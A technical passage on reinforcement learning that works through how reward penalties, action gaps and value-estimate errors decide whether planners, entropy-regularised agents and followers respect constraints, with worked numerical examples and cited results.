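A rule such as "take the shortcut in at most 10% of runs" limits an expected cost. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and entering the forbidden cell carries no penalty, the shortcut is worth 0.9 and the safe path 0.81. The best policy within this limit takes the shortcut in exactly 10% of runs and earns 0.819.

No reward makes an agent prefer taking the shortcut in 10% of runs to every other policy. The value of a mixed policy is the weighted average of the values of the policies it mixes, so it can be optimal only if all of them are. If taking the shortcut in 10% of runs is optimal, then always taking it is optimal too, even though that breaks the rule. The margin is therefore zero. In the example, the agent always takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 0.09 and never takes it if the penalty is above 0.09. At exactly 0.09, it earns 0.81 however often it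 takes the shortcut.

A reward can still enforce a stricter rule. With a penalty of 0.59, the action gap is 0.5, so by the ε/g bound an agent with ε = 0.05 takes the shortcut in at most 10% of runs, even if it randomises. An exactly optimal agent never takes the shortcut, so it gives up the 0.009 it could have gained within the limit. This loss is small here but grows with the value of the restricted action.

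The designer can use the whole allowance by keeping the limit separate from the reward. Many algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning raise the penalty when the agent exceeds the limit and lower it when the agent stays below, which in this example would keep the penalty near 0.09. Castellano and colleagues object that such methods typically respect the limit only in the long run, and may violate it an unbounded number of times during training. A limit on average damage also allows very bad runs. For example, an average of one unit per run allows 100 units in one run out of a hundred if the other runs cause none, which a limit on each run would forbid.

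Another way is to move the randomness into the environment. At the start of each run, a signal visible to the agent permits the shortcut with probability 0.1, and the penalty applies only when the signal forbids it. A deterministic policy can then take the shortcut in exactly 10% of runs. With a penalty of 0.5, that policy earns 0.819, while a policy that always takes the shortcut earns 0.45, so the margin is 0.369. This rule, too, is stricter than the original because it also determines which runs may include the shortcut.

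### Requirements over an infinite horizon

A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses a requirement on a whole infinite run, using operators such as "always" and "eventually". "Always avoid the cell" is a safety requirement, and "eventually reach the goal" is a reachability requirement. The best policy is the one most likely to satisfy the formula, and the timing of a violation or success does not matter.

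A designer who does not know the transition probabilities needs one reward that works for all of them. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward does this for safety or reachability, even if the reward can depend on the whole history.

In a small example, an agent can wait or pull a lever. In one environment, waiting is safe forever and the lever causes failure at once. In a second, each move spent waiting carries a small risk q of failure, while the lever brings permanent safety with probability q and otherwise immediate failure. Waiting forever in the second environment is sure to end in failure, so the policy most likely to stay safe pulls the lever at once. But small changes in the probabilities change discounted returns only slightly, so a reward that favours waiting in the first environment by any margin also favours it in the second when q is small enough. With γ = 0.9, q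 = 0.001 and a penalty of c for failure, the expected discounted penalty is about 0.01c for waiting and 0.999c for the lever.

Many designers would rank waiting above pulling the lever, as the reward does, because waiting gives about 1,000 safe moves on average and the lever nearly always causes a disaster immediately. The formula assigns no value to those safe moves, which is a reason to doubt that "always" was the right requirement.

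The same example explains why a policy that is nearly optimal for the reward need not be nearly optimal for the requirement. Suppose some reward favoured the lever in the second environment for every positive q. As q shrinks, the second environment approaches the first, so the lever must come within any ε of optimal reward in the first environment, where it always causes failure. No positive margin then separates the lever from the optimum there. Alur and colleagues' proof that no robust translation exists relies on the same kind of instability. The proof assumes that each step of a modified MDP takes at most a bounded number of steps in the real one, and they leave the unbounded case open.

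The difficulty remains even for algorithms that don't use rewards. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy with high probability, after a number of samples that does not depend on the unknown transition probabilities, if and only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it.

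Yang and colleagues' proof uses two environments with the same two actions. With probability p, one action leads to the goal and the other to a dead end; otherwise nothing happens. The environments differ only in which action is which, so an agent that has not yet seen either transition can only guess. To be right with 90% confidence, it needs at least log(0.2)/log(1-p) samples. That is about 160 samples for p = 0.01 and 1.6 million for p = 0.000001, and the number grows without limit as p approaches zero. When they ran existing algorithms with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the number of samples needed for 90% success also rose steeply as p fell. A discounted reward avoids the problem only because, when p is tiny, both actions earn almost nothing before discounting makes later rewards negligible, so the choice between them hardly matters.

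One remedy is to limit the requirement to a fixed number of steps. "Avoid the cell for 100 steps" is finitary, so an agent can learn it with a guarantee. Another is to find out more about the environment. Yang and colleagues point to an algorithm that has a guarantee if the user supplies the smallest transition probability, which the designer also needs for the crude lower bound on visit counts.

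Some methods instead build a reward with an adjustable parameter, such as γ. Alur and colleagues describe several whose optimal policies are correct once the parameter is large enough, but the threshold depends on the unknown probabilities. In the lever example with q = 0.001, γ has to exceed about 0.999999 before the lever earns more than waiting. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes such schemes as correct for the original formula only in a limit that cannot be reached.

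The problem is simpler if some policy can satisfy the requirement with certainty. For safety requirements, Zeitler and colleagues quote a result by Miller and others that turns any reward into a new one whose optimal value is the most that a perfectly safe policy can earn, and a deterministic stationary policy attains it. When the requirement is that something eventually happens, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose the agent must at some point enter a cell with a penalty of 1. Entering after t moves lowers the return by 0.9^t, so waiting longer is always better and no policy is optimal. But complying late lowers the return very little. Zeitler and colleagues therefore let the agent maximise reward for k steps, while it stays in states from which it can still meet the requirement, and then switch to a policy that meets it. The agent satisfies the requirement with probability one, and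 for any chosen ε, a large enough k keeps the loss in return below ε. They prove that an algorithm can find such a policy in polynomial time.

The most general positive results replace discounting with the long-run average reward per step. For safety, Alur and colleagues give a reward of 1 on every step until the first failure and 0 on every step after it. A run that never fails averages 1 and any other run averages 0, however late it fails, so the expected average equals the probability of staying safe. A policy within 0.05 of the best average is therefore within 0.05 of the best probability of staying safe. But the average can jump when a probability changes very slightly. In the lever example, the value of waiting drops from 1 to 0 as soon as q is positive, so an agent that learns from samples cannot tell how close to optimal it is.

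Other requirements need more memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that average rewards with a finite memory can express all ω-regular requirements, a class that includes LTL, without knowledge of the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues had left the question open for LTL. The paper shows why memory is needed with the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. If rewards depend only on the current transition, a car that visits once and then stays away forever has the same long-run average as one that never visits, even when the designer knows every probability. A reward with a counter solves this by giving 1 per step only while the number of visits is one. The translation guarantees that a policy with the highest possible average is also most likely to satisfy the requirement. The paper's learning algorithm solves a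 sequence of discounted problems and reaches such a policy only in the limit. By the theorem of Yang and colleagues, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimality after a fixed number of samples.

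## Planners with errors in their value estimates

Many planners fall short of the optimum because their estimates of action values are slightly wrong. An agent is greedy if it takes the action with the highest estimate in every state. The value error δ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the estimated and the true optimal action values. A greedy agent never takes a violating action in a state whose action gap exceeds 2δ. This holds however late or rarely the agent reaches that state, so late and unlikely hazards do not need the huge gaps that are necessary when only the loss of return is bounded.

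### A gap of more than twice the error

In a state with a positive gap g(s), the optimal action is allowed. Its true value is V\*(s), so its estimate is at least V\*(s) - δ. The best violating action is worth V\*(s) - g(s), so no violating action has an estimate above V\*(s) - g(s) + δ. If g(s) > 2δ, the optimal action has a higher estimate than any violating action, so the agent does not violate the constraint. It may still pick a suboptimal allowed action.

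The factor of two is necessary because, if g(s) ≤ 2δ, the estimates could be δ too low for every allowed action and δ too high for the best violating one, and the agent would then choose the violating action or face a tie. Mistakes that violate no constraint can still take the agent off the optimal route, so the gap has to exceed 2δ in every state the agent might reach that has a forbidden action. As before, the designer must also forbid any action that may lead to a state with no allowed action.

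Suppose the fork in the shortcut example comes after 50 moves, with γ = 0.9. An agent that may lose 0.05 of return needs a gap of 9.7 there. A greedy agent with a value error of 0.05 needs a gap of only 0.1, or a penalty of 0.19. These values are the same as for a fork at the start, because the greedy agent compares the two actions at the fork, where discounting has not shrunk the difference.

A designer could instead bound the lost return first and then apply the margin condition, but this requires a larger margin than necessary. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that a greedy agent loses at most 2δ/(1-γ) from any state. The performance difference lemma gives the same bound, because every action the agent takes has a gap of at most 2δ and the discounted visit counts add up to 1/(1-γ). For δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the bound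 is 1. A designer who knew only that the agent loses at most 1 from the start would need a gap of 194 at the fork after 50 moves. Because the bound holds from every state, the designer can apply it at the fork and reduce the required gap to 1, but this is still ten times the 0.1 that is enough.

Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss of return need not mean the agent nearly succeeds at its task. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 51 moves away, a policy that never reaches the goal loses just 0.005 at γ = 0.9. They advise choosing rewards and discount factors so that the policies that matter are robust to small numerical errors. A reward margin is meant to provide this robustness.

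Some planners store state values and look one move ahead to compare actions. If the state values are wrong by at most e and the planner has the correct rewards and transition probabilities, the action values it computes are wrong by at most γe, so the gap only has to exceed 2γe. If its rewards are also wrong by up to ρ, for instance because it learned them from data, the gap has to exceed 2(γe + ρ). Singh and Yee prove loss bounds for these two cases that contain the same terms, divided by 1-γ.

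### How many sweeps value iteration needs

Value iteration is one of the few methods for which the designer can calculate the error in advance. Suppose no reward is larger than 1 in size and γ = 0.9. Optimal values then lie between -10 and 10, so if the planner starts with all state values at zero, its error is at most 10. Each sweep multiplies this bound by 0.9, and so does the look ahead in the final greedy step. After k sweeps and the greedy step, the action values are wrong by at most 10 × 0.9^(k+1), and the agent is safe if

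20 × 0.9^(k+1) < g.

For a gap of 0.5, this requires 35 sweeps before the greedy step. For a gap of 0.05, it requires 56.

| Action gap | Sweeps at γ = 0.9 | Sweeps at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | 596 |
| 0.05 | 56 | 825 |
| 0.005 | 78 | 1,054 |

At γ = 0.9, a gap ten times smaller requires about 22 more sweeps, which take little compute in a small MDP. A designer who can run the extra sweeps does not need a large gap to protect against this kind of error. The discount factor affects the number of sweeps much more than the gap does.

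These numbers are for the worst case, and a planner can often stop earlier. Singh and Yee quote a 1971 result by Porteus that bounds the error by how much the planner's values are still changing. If one more sweep would change no state value by more than x, the current values are within x/(1-γ) of the optimal ones. At γ = 0.9, the action values in the greedy step are then within 9x, so a gap of 0.5 is safe once x falls below 0.027.

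In the original shortcut example, two sweeps are enough even for c = 0.091, where the gap is 0.001 and the general bound requires 93. If the planner stops after one sweep, however, it enters the forbidden cell, because the reward for the goal has reached the estimate for the shortcut but not the estimate for the longer safe path. It values the shortcut at 0.809 and the safe path at 0. With no sweeps, it would have compared -0.091 with 0 and stayed out. A penalty above 0.9 keeps it out at every stage, so a larger gap can make up for stopping early.

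Under the general bound, increasing the penalty does less to reduce the number of sweeps required. The bound requires 29 sweeps with c = 1, and at least 28 however large the penalty is. This is because a larger penalty widens the range of possible values as well as the gap, as with the relative margin.

### Tasks in which small gaps are rare

Farahmand uses the two-action case of the 2δ condition as a step in a proof that bounds lost return. He assumes that small gaps are uncommon, in the sense that for every t > 0, the share of states with a gap above 0 and at most t is no more than c_g t^ζ. Here c_g and ζ are constants of the task, and states are weighted by how often the optimal policy visits them in the long run. A larger ζ means that small gaps are rarer.

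A greedy agent chooses wrongly only in states with a gap of at most 2δ. These make up at most c_g(2δ)^ζ of all states, not counting ties, and each wrong choice loses at most 2δ. Multiplying the two bounds gives c_g(2δ)^(1+ζ). The final bound also includes a factor for how much more often another policy might visit a state than the optimal policy does. With ζ = 1, halving the error divides this bound by four but Singh and Yee's bound only by two. In Farahmand's example, a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95, the value error after k sweeps shrinks roughly as γ^k and the lost return as γ^(1.85k). At these rates, 50 sweeps reduce the error to about 8% of its initial size and the loss to about 1%.

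A designer with constraints cares about the share of states where the agent may choose wrongly, which falls only as δ^ζ. With c_g = 1, ζ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the agent may choose wrongly in 10% of states even though the average value lost per decision is at most 0.01. The assumption also leaves out zero gaps, because a wrong choice between tied actions loses no value. However, a tie between an allowed and a forbidden action can still lead to a violation. Finally, states that the optimal policy never visits have no weight in the average. A designer who sets the rewards can avoid all three problems by making the gap to every violating action larger than 2δ.

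Later work extends the faster rate to other algorithms. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) applies the assumption to policy iteration, where the gaps are between the action values of the agent's current policy. *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a similar speed-up for agents that learn from a fixed dataset, given a bound on the error at each state and action.

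*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) studies planners that score each action with a predictive model and a neural network that estimates state values. If the scores are wrong by about Λ, the error from choosing wrong actions is of order Λ^(1+α/p), where α corresponds to ζ and a larger p weights large errors more heavily in the average. With p = 1 this is Farahmand's exponent, and a one-step example shows that the exponent cannot be improved.

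Continuous actions, such as steering angles, need a different condition. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) notes that their action gaps typically vanish, because a slightly different action is worth almost as much as the best one. It assumes instead that an action at distance d from the optimal ones loses at least κd^p, where κ can vary between states. By the 2δ argument, a greedy agent then stays within (2δ/κ)^(1/p) of an optimal action. For κ = 1, p = 2 and δ = 0.02, this distance is 0.2. The designer can therefore place the optimum more than 0.2 away from the nearest forbidden action, or add a penalty that makes the value drop sharply at the boundary.

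### Widening the gap inside the learner

Changing how the learner updates its values can also widen the gap without changing the reward. In each sweep, value iteration applies the Bellman operator, which sets the value of an action to its expected reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. Bellemare and colleagues propose replacements for this operator that lower the estimates of suboptimal actions.

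When an action leads back to the same state, the consistent Bellman operator assumes that the agent will take that action again, whereas the usual operator assumes that it will switch to the best one. In the cake example, this widens the gap from x to 1.8x at γ = 0.9. The new gap equals the policy margin, because the estimate now describes an agent that keeps eating.

Advantage learning, Baird's older method, applies more widely. After the usual update, it subtracts α times the amount by which the action's previous estimate fell below the best estimate in that state, for some α between 0 and 1. In the limit, a gap of g grows to g′, where g′ = g + αg′, so g′ = g/(1-α). With α = 0.9, every gap becomes ten times as large.

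Bellemare and colleagues prove that a family of such operators is safe to use when the learner can represent the values exactly. An operator in this family never gives a higher value than the Bellman operator, and never gives a value lower than the Bellman operator's by more than α times the current gap, where α < 1. Under these conditions, the highest estimate in each state converges to the true optimal value, suboptimal actions stay suboptimal, and no gap ends up smaller than the true one. The operator may wrongly lower the value of the optimal action early on, but not indefinitely.

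The consistent operator was tested on a simulated bicycle that has to stay upright and reach a goal 1 km away. The planner stored values only at the points of a coarse six-dimensional grid and interpolated between them. It learned to balance and to reach the goal in fewer sweeps with the consistent operator than with the Bellman operator. On a still coarser grid, it found a way to the goal only with the consistent operator.

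Experiments on 60 Atari games changed only the update rule of a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates action values. Advantage learning scored significantly higher than the original DQN on 37 games and significantly lower on one. A variant that favours repeating the previous action was better on 35 and worse on one. In a second set of runs, with longer training, advantage learning improved scores by 27.0% on average and the variant by 32.5%, but the medians were only 8.4% and 9.1%, so a few games account for much of the gain. The action gaps, measured in one episode of Space Invaders, were clearly larger with both new update rules. The estimated values were also lower and closer to the true ones, so the higher scores may be partly due to reduced overestimation as well as to the larger gaps.

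Whether a wider gap prevents wrong choices depends on where the errors come from. At the last decision of a run, later values play no part. Under advantage learning, the right action's lead over the wrong one after each sweep is then the sum of g, the new error in the comparison, and α times the previous lead. If the error is the same in every sweep, it grows by the same factor as the gap, so the learner makes the same mistakes as it would with the original gap.

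Errors that vary independently from sweep to sweep partly cancel. With α = 0.9, the average lead grows by a factor of 10, but its random spread grows by a factor of only 2.3. *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (2022) describes a similar averaging effect in Munchausen RL, which adds the logarithm of the agent's own action probability to its reward, and links that method to advantage learning. Widening the lead helps most when an error of fixed size enters afterwards, as interpolation error may on the bicycle.

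The drawback of advantage learning is that it corrects a wrong ranking of actions more slowly. Suppose the true gap is 0.01 and the wrong action starts with a lead of 0.5. If the values are accurate from then on, the Bellman operator puts the right action ahead after one sweep, while advantage learning takes 18 sweeps with α = 0.9 and 41 with α = 0.99.

These operators do not replace a margin in the reward. With a penalty of 0.091 in the shortcut example, advantage learning at α = 0.9 increases the gap from 0.001 to 0.01. Raising the penalty to 0.2 gives a gap of 0.11 and protects any greedy planner with a value error below 0.055, whatever update rule it uses. If the penalty is 0.05, the shortcut is optimal by 0.04, and advantage learning widens that gap to 0.4. Advantage learning also leaves ties and the policy margin unchanged, so an agent that may lose ε of return is as likely to be safe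 as before. Designers who control the learner can use these operators as extra protection once the reward ranks the allowed action first.

Researchers still use the two properties to judge new operators. *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) builds advantage learning into the policy evaluation operator. *Mirror Descent Actor Critic via Bounded Advantage Learning* (2025) shows that its operator meets the two conditions of Bellemare and colleagues in the limit as one of its parameters goes to zero.

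*Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer to the network rather than changing the operator. The layer enlarges the average of the network's outputs in each state but keeps the differences between them, so outputs of 3 and 1 might become action values of 7 and 5. The network can then quickly learn the level that all actions share and use more of its capacity for the differences.

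This layer reduced overestimation in all 57 Atari games tested and increased the relative action gap in a large majority of them. The relative gap here is the action gap divided by the size of the average action value, so part of the increase may come from the smaller values. The result does not establish that the gap grew relative to the error.

An experiment in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* shows why the size of the gap alone explains little. On a chain of 50 states, learners with low discount factors and shared features performed badly. Multiplying all rewards by 100 made the gaps 100 times as large but did not noticeably change the results. This is consistent with the 2δ condition, because the errors of a linear learner that starts at zero also grow by a factor of 100. The paper attributes the poor performance to gaps that vary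 in size across states, and its method makes them more even by learning the logarithm of the values. A large gap in one state does not make up for a small gap in another state where the error is just as large.

### When only the average error is known

The 2δ condition needs a bound on the error in every state, which few learners that use function approximation can provide. A neural network computes the values of all states from shared weights, and training reduces its average squared error over the collected experience. The error can be of any size in a state missing from that experience. Singh and Yee pointed out in 1994 that there were few guarantees that such learners would obtain good approximations.

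The errors also keep changing during training. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how each update on a small batch of experience changes the network's outputs for states outside the batch. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that in a typical DQN on Atari games, a handful of updates changes the greedy action in a large fraction of states. So an error bound that held at one point in training may not hold a few updates later.

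The gap in value between the best and second-best actions can be tiny in these games. For Seaquest, Nagarajan and colleagues cite an average action value of 15 and an average gap of 0.04. To rule out a wrong choice at that gap, the error has to be below 0.02, or 0.13% of the average value. These gaps were measured under an ordinary game score, so a reward designed around constraints could have much larger gaps where they matter.

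Even errors that average zero cause wrong choices when the gap between two actions' true values is small, as *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) points out. If the two value estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the agent picks the worse action 29% of the time when the gap is 0.04 and 0.2% of the time when it is 0.2.

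The average error still limits the share of states in which the greedy agent can violate a constraint. If the largest error in each state averages ē over some distribution of states, it can reach g/2 in at most a fraction 2ē/g of states under that distribution. With a gap of 0.5 and an average error of 0.01, the agent can violate a constraint in at most 4% of states. If the root-mean-square error is 0.02, the limit is 4 × 0.02²/0.5², or 0.64%. Doubling the gap halves the first limit and divides the second by four, provided the errors do not grow with it.

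These shares refer to the states over which the designer measured the error, but the agent may spend its time elsewhere. It may even visit badly estimated states more often, because it tends to choose actions whose values it overestimates. If the agent visits some states up to 20 times as often as they appear in the data, the 4% limit becomes 80%. Farahmand's theorem has a version for average errors, which includes a factor of this kind and gives a slower rate. For ζ = 1, lost return falls with the square of the largest error, but only with the 4/3 power of the root-mean-square error.

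*Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022) limits how often the learned policy disagrees with the optimal one in the states that the optimal policy visits. If the optimal policy satisfies the constraints, this also bounds the chance of a violation, because the agent passes through the same states as the optimal policy and violates no constraint until the two first disagree. With a disagreement probability of 0.1% at each of 50 moves, the chance of any violation is at most 5%. But there must now be a gap in value between the optimal action and every alternative, even harmless ones, because any disagreement may take the agent into states that the guarantee does not cover. A smaller gap also requires more data.

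A large gap does not by itself make the values easy to estimate. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) constructs MDPs in which the optimal action values are an exact linear function of known features and the gap in the start state is at least 1/4, but planning still takes exponentially long in the worst case.

Some errors also grow with the penalty. The planners that Kolomeytsev studies score an action by predicting a single next state, and he proves that errors in such scores can leave a loss of return that never disappears. Suppose a fast route is worth 0.09 more than a safe one but has a 0.05 probability of a collision, which carries a penalty of c. Ignoring discounting, the safe route's true advantage is 0.05c - 0.09. A planner that predicts only the most likely outcome leaves out the collision, so it overestimates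 the fast route by 0.05c, which exceeds that advantage for every c. It therefore takes the fast route however large the penalty is, and the remedy is a model that includes the collision.

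## Agents that take worse actions with small probability

An agent with exact values can still violate a constraint if it chooses its actions partly at random. In an entropy-regularised agent, the probability of an action falls exponentially as its value drops. A moderate gap in value between permitted and violating actions therefore makes violations rare, and each further tenfold reduction requires the same increase in the gap. Other agents act at random at a fixed rate, so a larger gap does not make them violate the constraint less often in a given state.

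### The entropy-regularised agent

Entropy measures how random a choice is. If the agent takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the entropy in s is -Σ_a π(a | s) ln π(a | s). It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action, and reaches its maximum, ln|A|, if all |A| actions are equally likely. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) defines the entropy-regularised value in the usual way, as the expected discounted reward plus a constant τ, called the temperature, times the expected discounted entropy. Designers add the entropy term to encourage exploration and make behaviour smoother, according to *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

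An agent that maximises this sum values an action by the reward and the entropy it expects to collect afterwards. These soft values satisfy

Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V_soft(s′)],

V_soft(s) = τ ln Σ_a exp(Q_soft(s, a)/τ),

where E is the average over the next state s′. The agent then takes action a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s, b)/τ).

As τ approaches zero, V_soft approaches the ordinary optimal value. At any positive τ, every action has positive probability, as *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out.

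In the shortcut example, suppose the agent has a choice only in the start cell. It collects no entropy after that, so the soft values of the two routes equal their ordinary values, and the gap is c - 0.09. At τ = 0.1, the agent takes the shortcut in almost half of all runs if c = 0.091, in 25% of runs if c = 0.2, and in 0.1% of runs if c = 0.78.

The probability that this agent takes a worse action depends on the ratio of the gap to τ. Multiplying every reward by 100 therefore makes worse actions less likely as long as τ stays the same, although it leaves the relative margin unchanged. If the learning algorithm raises τ to keep the entropy at a set level, the benefit disappears.

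### A gap that grows with the logarithm of the risk

Suppose k of the actions in a state violate a constraint. Let G be the soft gap, the soft value of the best allowed action minus that of the best violating action. The denominator of π(a | s) is larger than the term for the best allowed action, so each violating action has a probability below exp(-G/τ). The chance of a violation in that state is therefore below k exp(-G/τ), and it stays below q if

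G ≥ τ ln(k/q).

With τ = 0.1, four violating actions among five, and q = 0.001, the rule gives a soft gap of 0.1 × ln 4,000 = 0.83. The rule is nearly exact when the violating actions are equally good and only one action is allowed. In that case the chance of taking a violating action is k/(k + exp(G/τ)), and a soft gap smaller by τ ln(1/(1-q)), or 0.0001, would be enough.

Reducing q by a factor of ten adds τ ln 10 to the required gap, which is 0.23 at τ = 0.1. Under the ε/g limit for general randomised policies, the same reduction requires a gap ten times as large. The required gap also grows with the logarithm of the number of violating actions. If the designer splits one forbidden steering angle into ten nearly identical ones, the agent becomes up to ten times as likely to pick one of them, and the gap must grow by another 0.23.

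As with greedy planners, how late the agent reaches the state makes no difference. But the chance of a violation accumulates over repeated visits. At 0.1% per visit, it reaches 9.5% after 100 visits. To keep the total below 1% over a million visits, the designer needs q = 0.00000001 and a soft gap of 1.98. If the agent returns to the same choice forever, it will eventually violate the constraint, however large the gap.

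Some agents start from a reference policy π₀ and are penalized for deviating from it. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) uses a penalty of τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If π₀ chooses uniformly, this penalty is equivalent to the entropy bonus, apart from a constant. In general, the agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q_soft/τ) times the action's reference probability. If the reference policy takes the best allowed action half the time and the forbidden actions 1% of the time in total, the soft gap for q = 0.001 is only 0.1 × ln(0.02/0.001) = 0.30. If the reference policy never takes a forbidden action, neither does the agent, because the penalty would be infinite.

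### From soft values to ordinary values

A designer who has calculated the gap g from ordinary values, which exclude the entropy bonus, needs a larger gap. The agent may prefer a violating action because it leads to a region with more options, where the agent can earn a larger entropy bonus.

The entropy in a state is at most ln|A|, so the total bonus from the next state onwards is worth between 0 and τ ln|A|/(1-γ). Seen from the current state, this is discounted by γ. The soft value of any action therefore lies between Q\* and Q\* + γτ ln|A|/(1-γ). In the worst case, the best violating action gets the whole bonus and the best allowed action gets none. The chance of a violation stays below q if

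g ≥ τ ln(k/q) + γτ ln|A|/(1-γ).

With τ = 0.1, five actions and γ = 0.9, the second term is 1.45, so the gap has to be 2.28 instead of 0.83.

In the worst case, the one allowed action leads into a corridor where four of the five actions carry enormous penalties, so the agent has almost no freedom there. Each of the four forbidden actions leads to an open field where all five actions are equally good forever. If the allowed action is better by 0.83 in ordinary values, the forbidden actions are still better by 0.62 in soft values, and the agent violates the constraint 99.95% of the time. If the gap in ordinary values is 2.28, the agent violates it 0.1% of the time.

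| Allowed chance per visit | Soft gap | Ordinary gap, γ = 0.9 | Ordinary gap, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 1.82 | 16.30 |
| 1% | 0.60 | 2.05 | 16.53 |
| 0.1% | 0.83 | 2.28 | 16.76 |
| 0.0001% | 1.52 | 2.97 | 17.45 |

At γ = 0.99, nearly all of the required gap comes from the possible entropy bonus and very little from the allowed chance. A designer who knows τ and the transition probabilities can avoid this worst-case allowance by computing the soft values directly. Value iteration computes them if V_soft replaces the maximum in each sweep. If the computed soft gap is 0.5 and the rule requires 0.83, raising the penalty on the forbidden actions by a little over 0.33 is usually enough.

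If we used only a bound on the agent's lost return, we would need a far larger gap to guarantee as few violations. The entropy bonus is worth at most τ ln|A|/(1-γ) in total, so the agent never gives up more return than that, which is 1.61 here. Müller and Cayci state this well-known bound for returns multiplied by (1-γ), so their version omits the divisor 1-γ. An agent that violates with probability 0.1% per visit has a discounted violation count of at most 0.01. Guaranteeing the same count with the ε/g limit, which uses only the lost return, requires a gap of 1.61/0.01 = 161.

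The loss is usually much smaller than 1.61 when τ is small. Müller and Cayci prove that it shrinks as exp(-Δ/τ), up to a polynomial factor, where the constant Δ > 0 depends on the MDP. They also prove a matching lower bound. In the shortcut example with c = 1 and τ = 0.1, the loss is 0.0001, while the general bound for this single choice is 0.069. Halving τ halves the bound but makes the loss about 9,000 times smaller.

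Lowering τ does not break ties between equally good actions. Müller and Cayci show that as τ falls, the policy approaches an optimal policy with the most entropy, in a generalised sense of entropy. If two actions are equally good and the agent has no choices to make afterwards, it will therefore keep taking each half the time, even if a constraint forbids one of them.

### Designing rewards for a follower

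In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu and colleagues (2024) consider the payoff from a whole run instead of the chance of a violation in one state. A leader has a limited budget for changing the reward function of a follower, who then chooses a policy. The leader judges that policy by its own reward function. A designer who wants an agent to satisfy constraints is in the leader's position.

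Suppose the forbidden cell carries no penalty, but the leader can pay the follower x for the first move on the safe path. That path is then worth 0.81 + x and the shortcut 0.9, so a payment of 0.09 creates a tie. If the leader assumes that the follower will break ties in the leader's favour, this is the smallest payment that works, but a follower that breaks ties differently takes the shortcut.

Existing methods typically assume the leader knows the follower's reward function exactly, and small errors in the model can change the result. The payments that make a given policy optimal form a region, and on its inner boundaries some other policy is equally good. Wu and colleagues look for an interior-point allocation, a set of payments inside the region, where the intended policy remains best after any sufficiently small change. The allocation is optimal if it also gives the leader the highest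 payoff the budget allows.

An optimal interior-point allocation protects the leader against uncertainty about how the follower breaks ties and how it perceives payments. If the follower may value a payment at 10% less than its true size, the leader in the example must pay more than 0.1. The allocation also protects against bounded rationality, where the follower does not always choose the best policy.

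Such an allocation requires some slack in the budget. The leader needs 0.09 to create a tie, so a budget of 0.10 lets it give the safe path a lead of 0.01. For a special form of the leader's reward function, Wu and colleagues give two conditions under which an optimal interior-point allocation exists. One concerns the budget, and the other requires an allocation that works however the follower breaks ties. Most of their results carry over to general leader rewards if the leader designs a whole reward function instead of an allocation.

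The leader can compute the allocation with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables represent the follower's discrete choice of actions, while payments and values can vary continuously.

For an entropy-regularised follower, Wu and colleagues prove that the leader keeps at least a fraction

1 - 2τ ln|A| / (b(1-γ))

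of the intended payoff, where b is the margin by which the intended policy beats the alternatives. A similar bound follows from the loss of return. Every randomised policy earns the same as some mixture of deterministic ones. If policies other than the intended one have a total weight of w in this mixture, the follower loses at least wb. But it loses at most τ ln|A|/(1-γ), so w is at most τ ln|A|/(b(1-γ)). If the leader's payoffs are never negative, the leader keeps at least a fraction 1 - w. This argument gives the same expression without the factor of 2.

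The same reasoning applies to a follower that may choose any policy whose loss relative to the best one is at most ε. Wu and colleagues call this a δ-optimal response, using δ for ε. If ε = 0.05 and b = 0.5, policies other than the best one have a total weight of at most 10%, so the leader keeps at least 90% of the payoff.

The bound for entropy-regularised followers is weak. With τ = 0.1, five actions and γ = 0.9, it requires b = 32 to guarantee 90% of the payoff and b = 3,219 to guarantee 99.9%. The logarithmic rule gives a much stronger guarantee from the same margin. A policy that differs from the intended one in a single state must earn at least b less, and its discounted visit count there is at most 1/(1-γ). The action gap is therefore at least b(1-γ) in every state that the intended policy visits. With b = 25.1, every alternative action in those states is worse by at least 2.51, and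 the follower deviates with probability at most 0.01% per move. A leader who receives the same non-negative payoff on every move then keeps 99.9% of it.

### Random actions at a fixed rate

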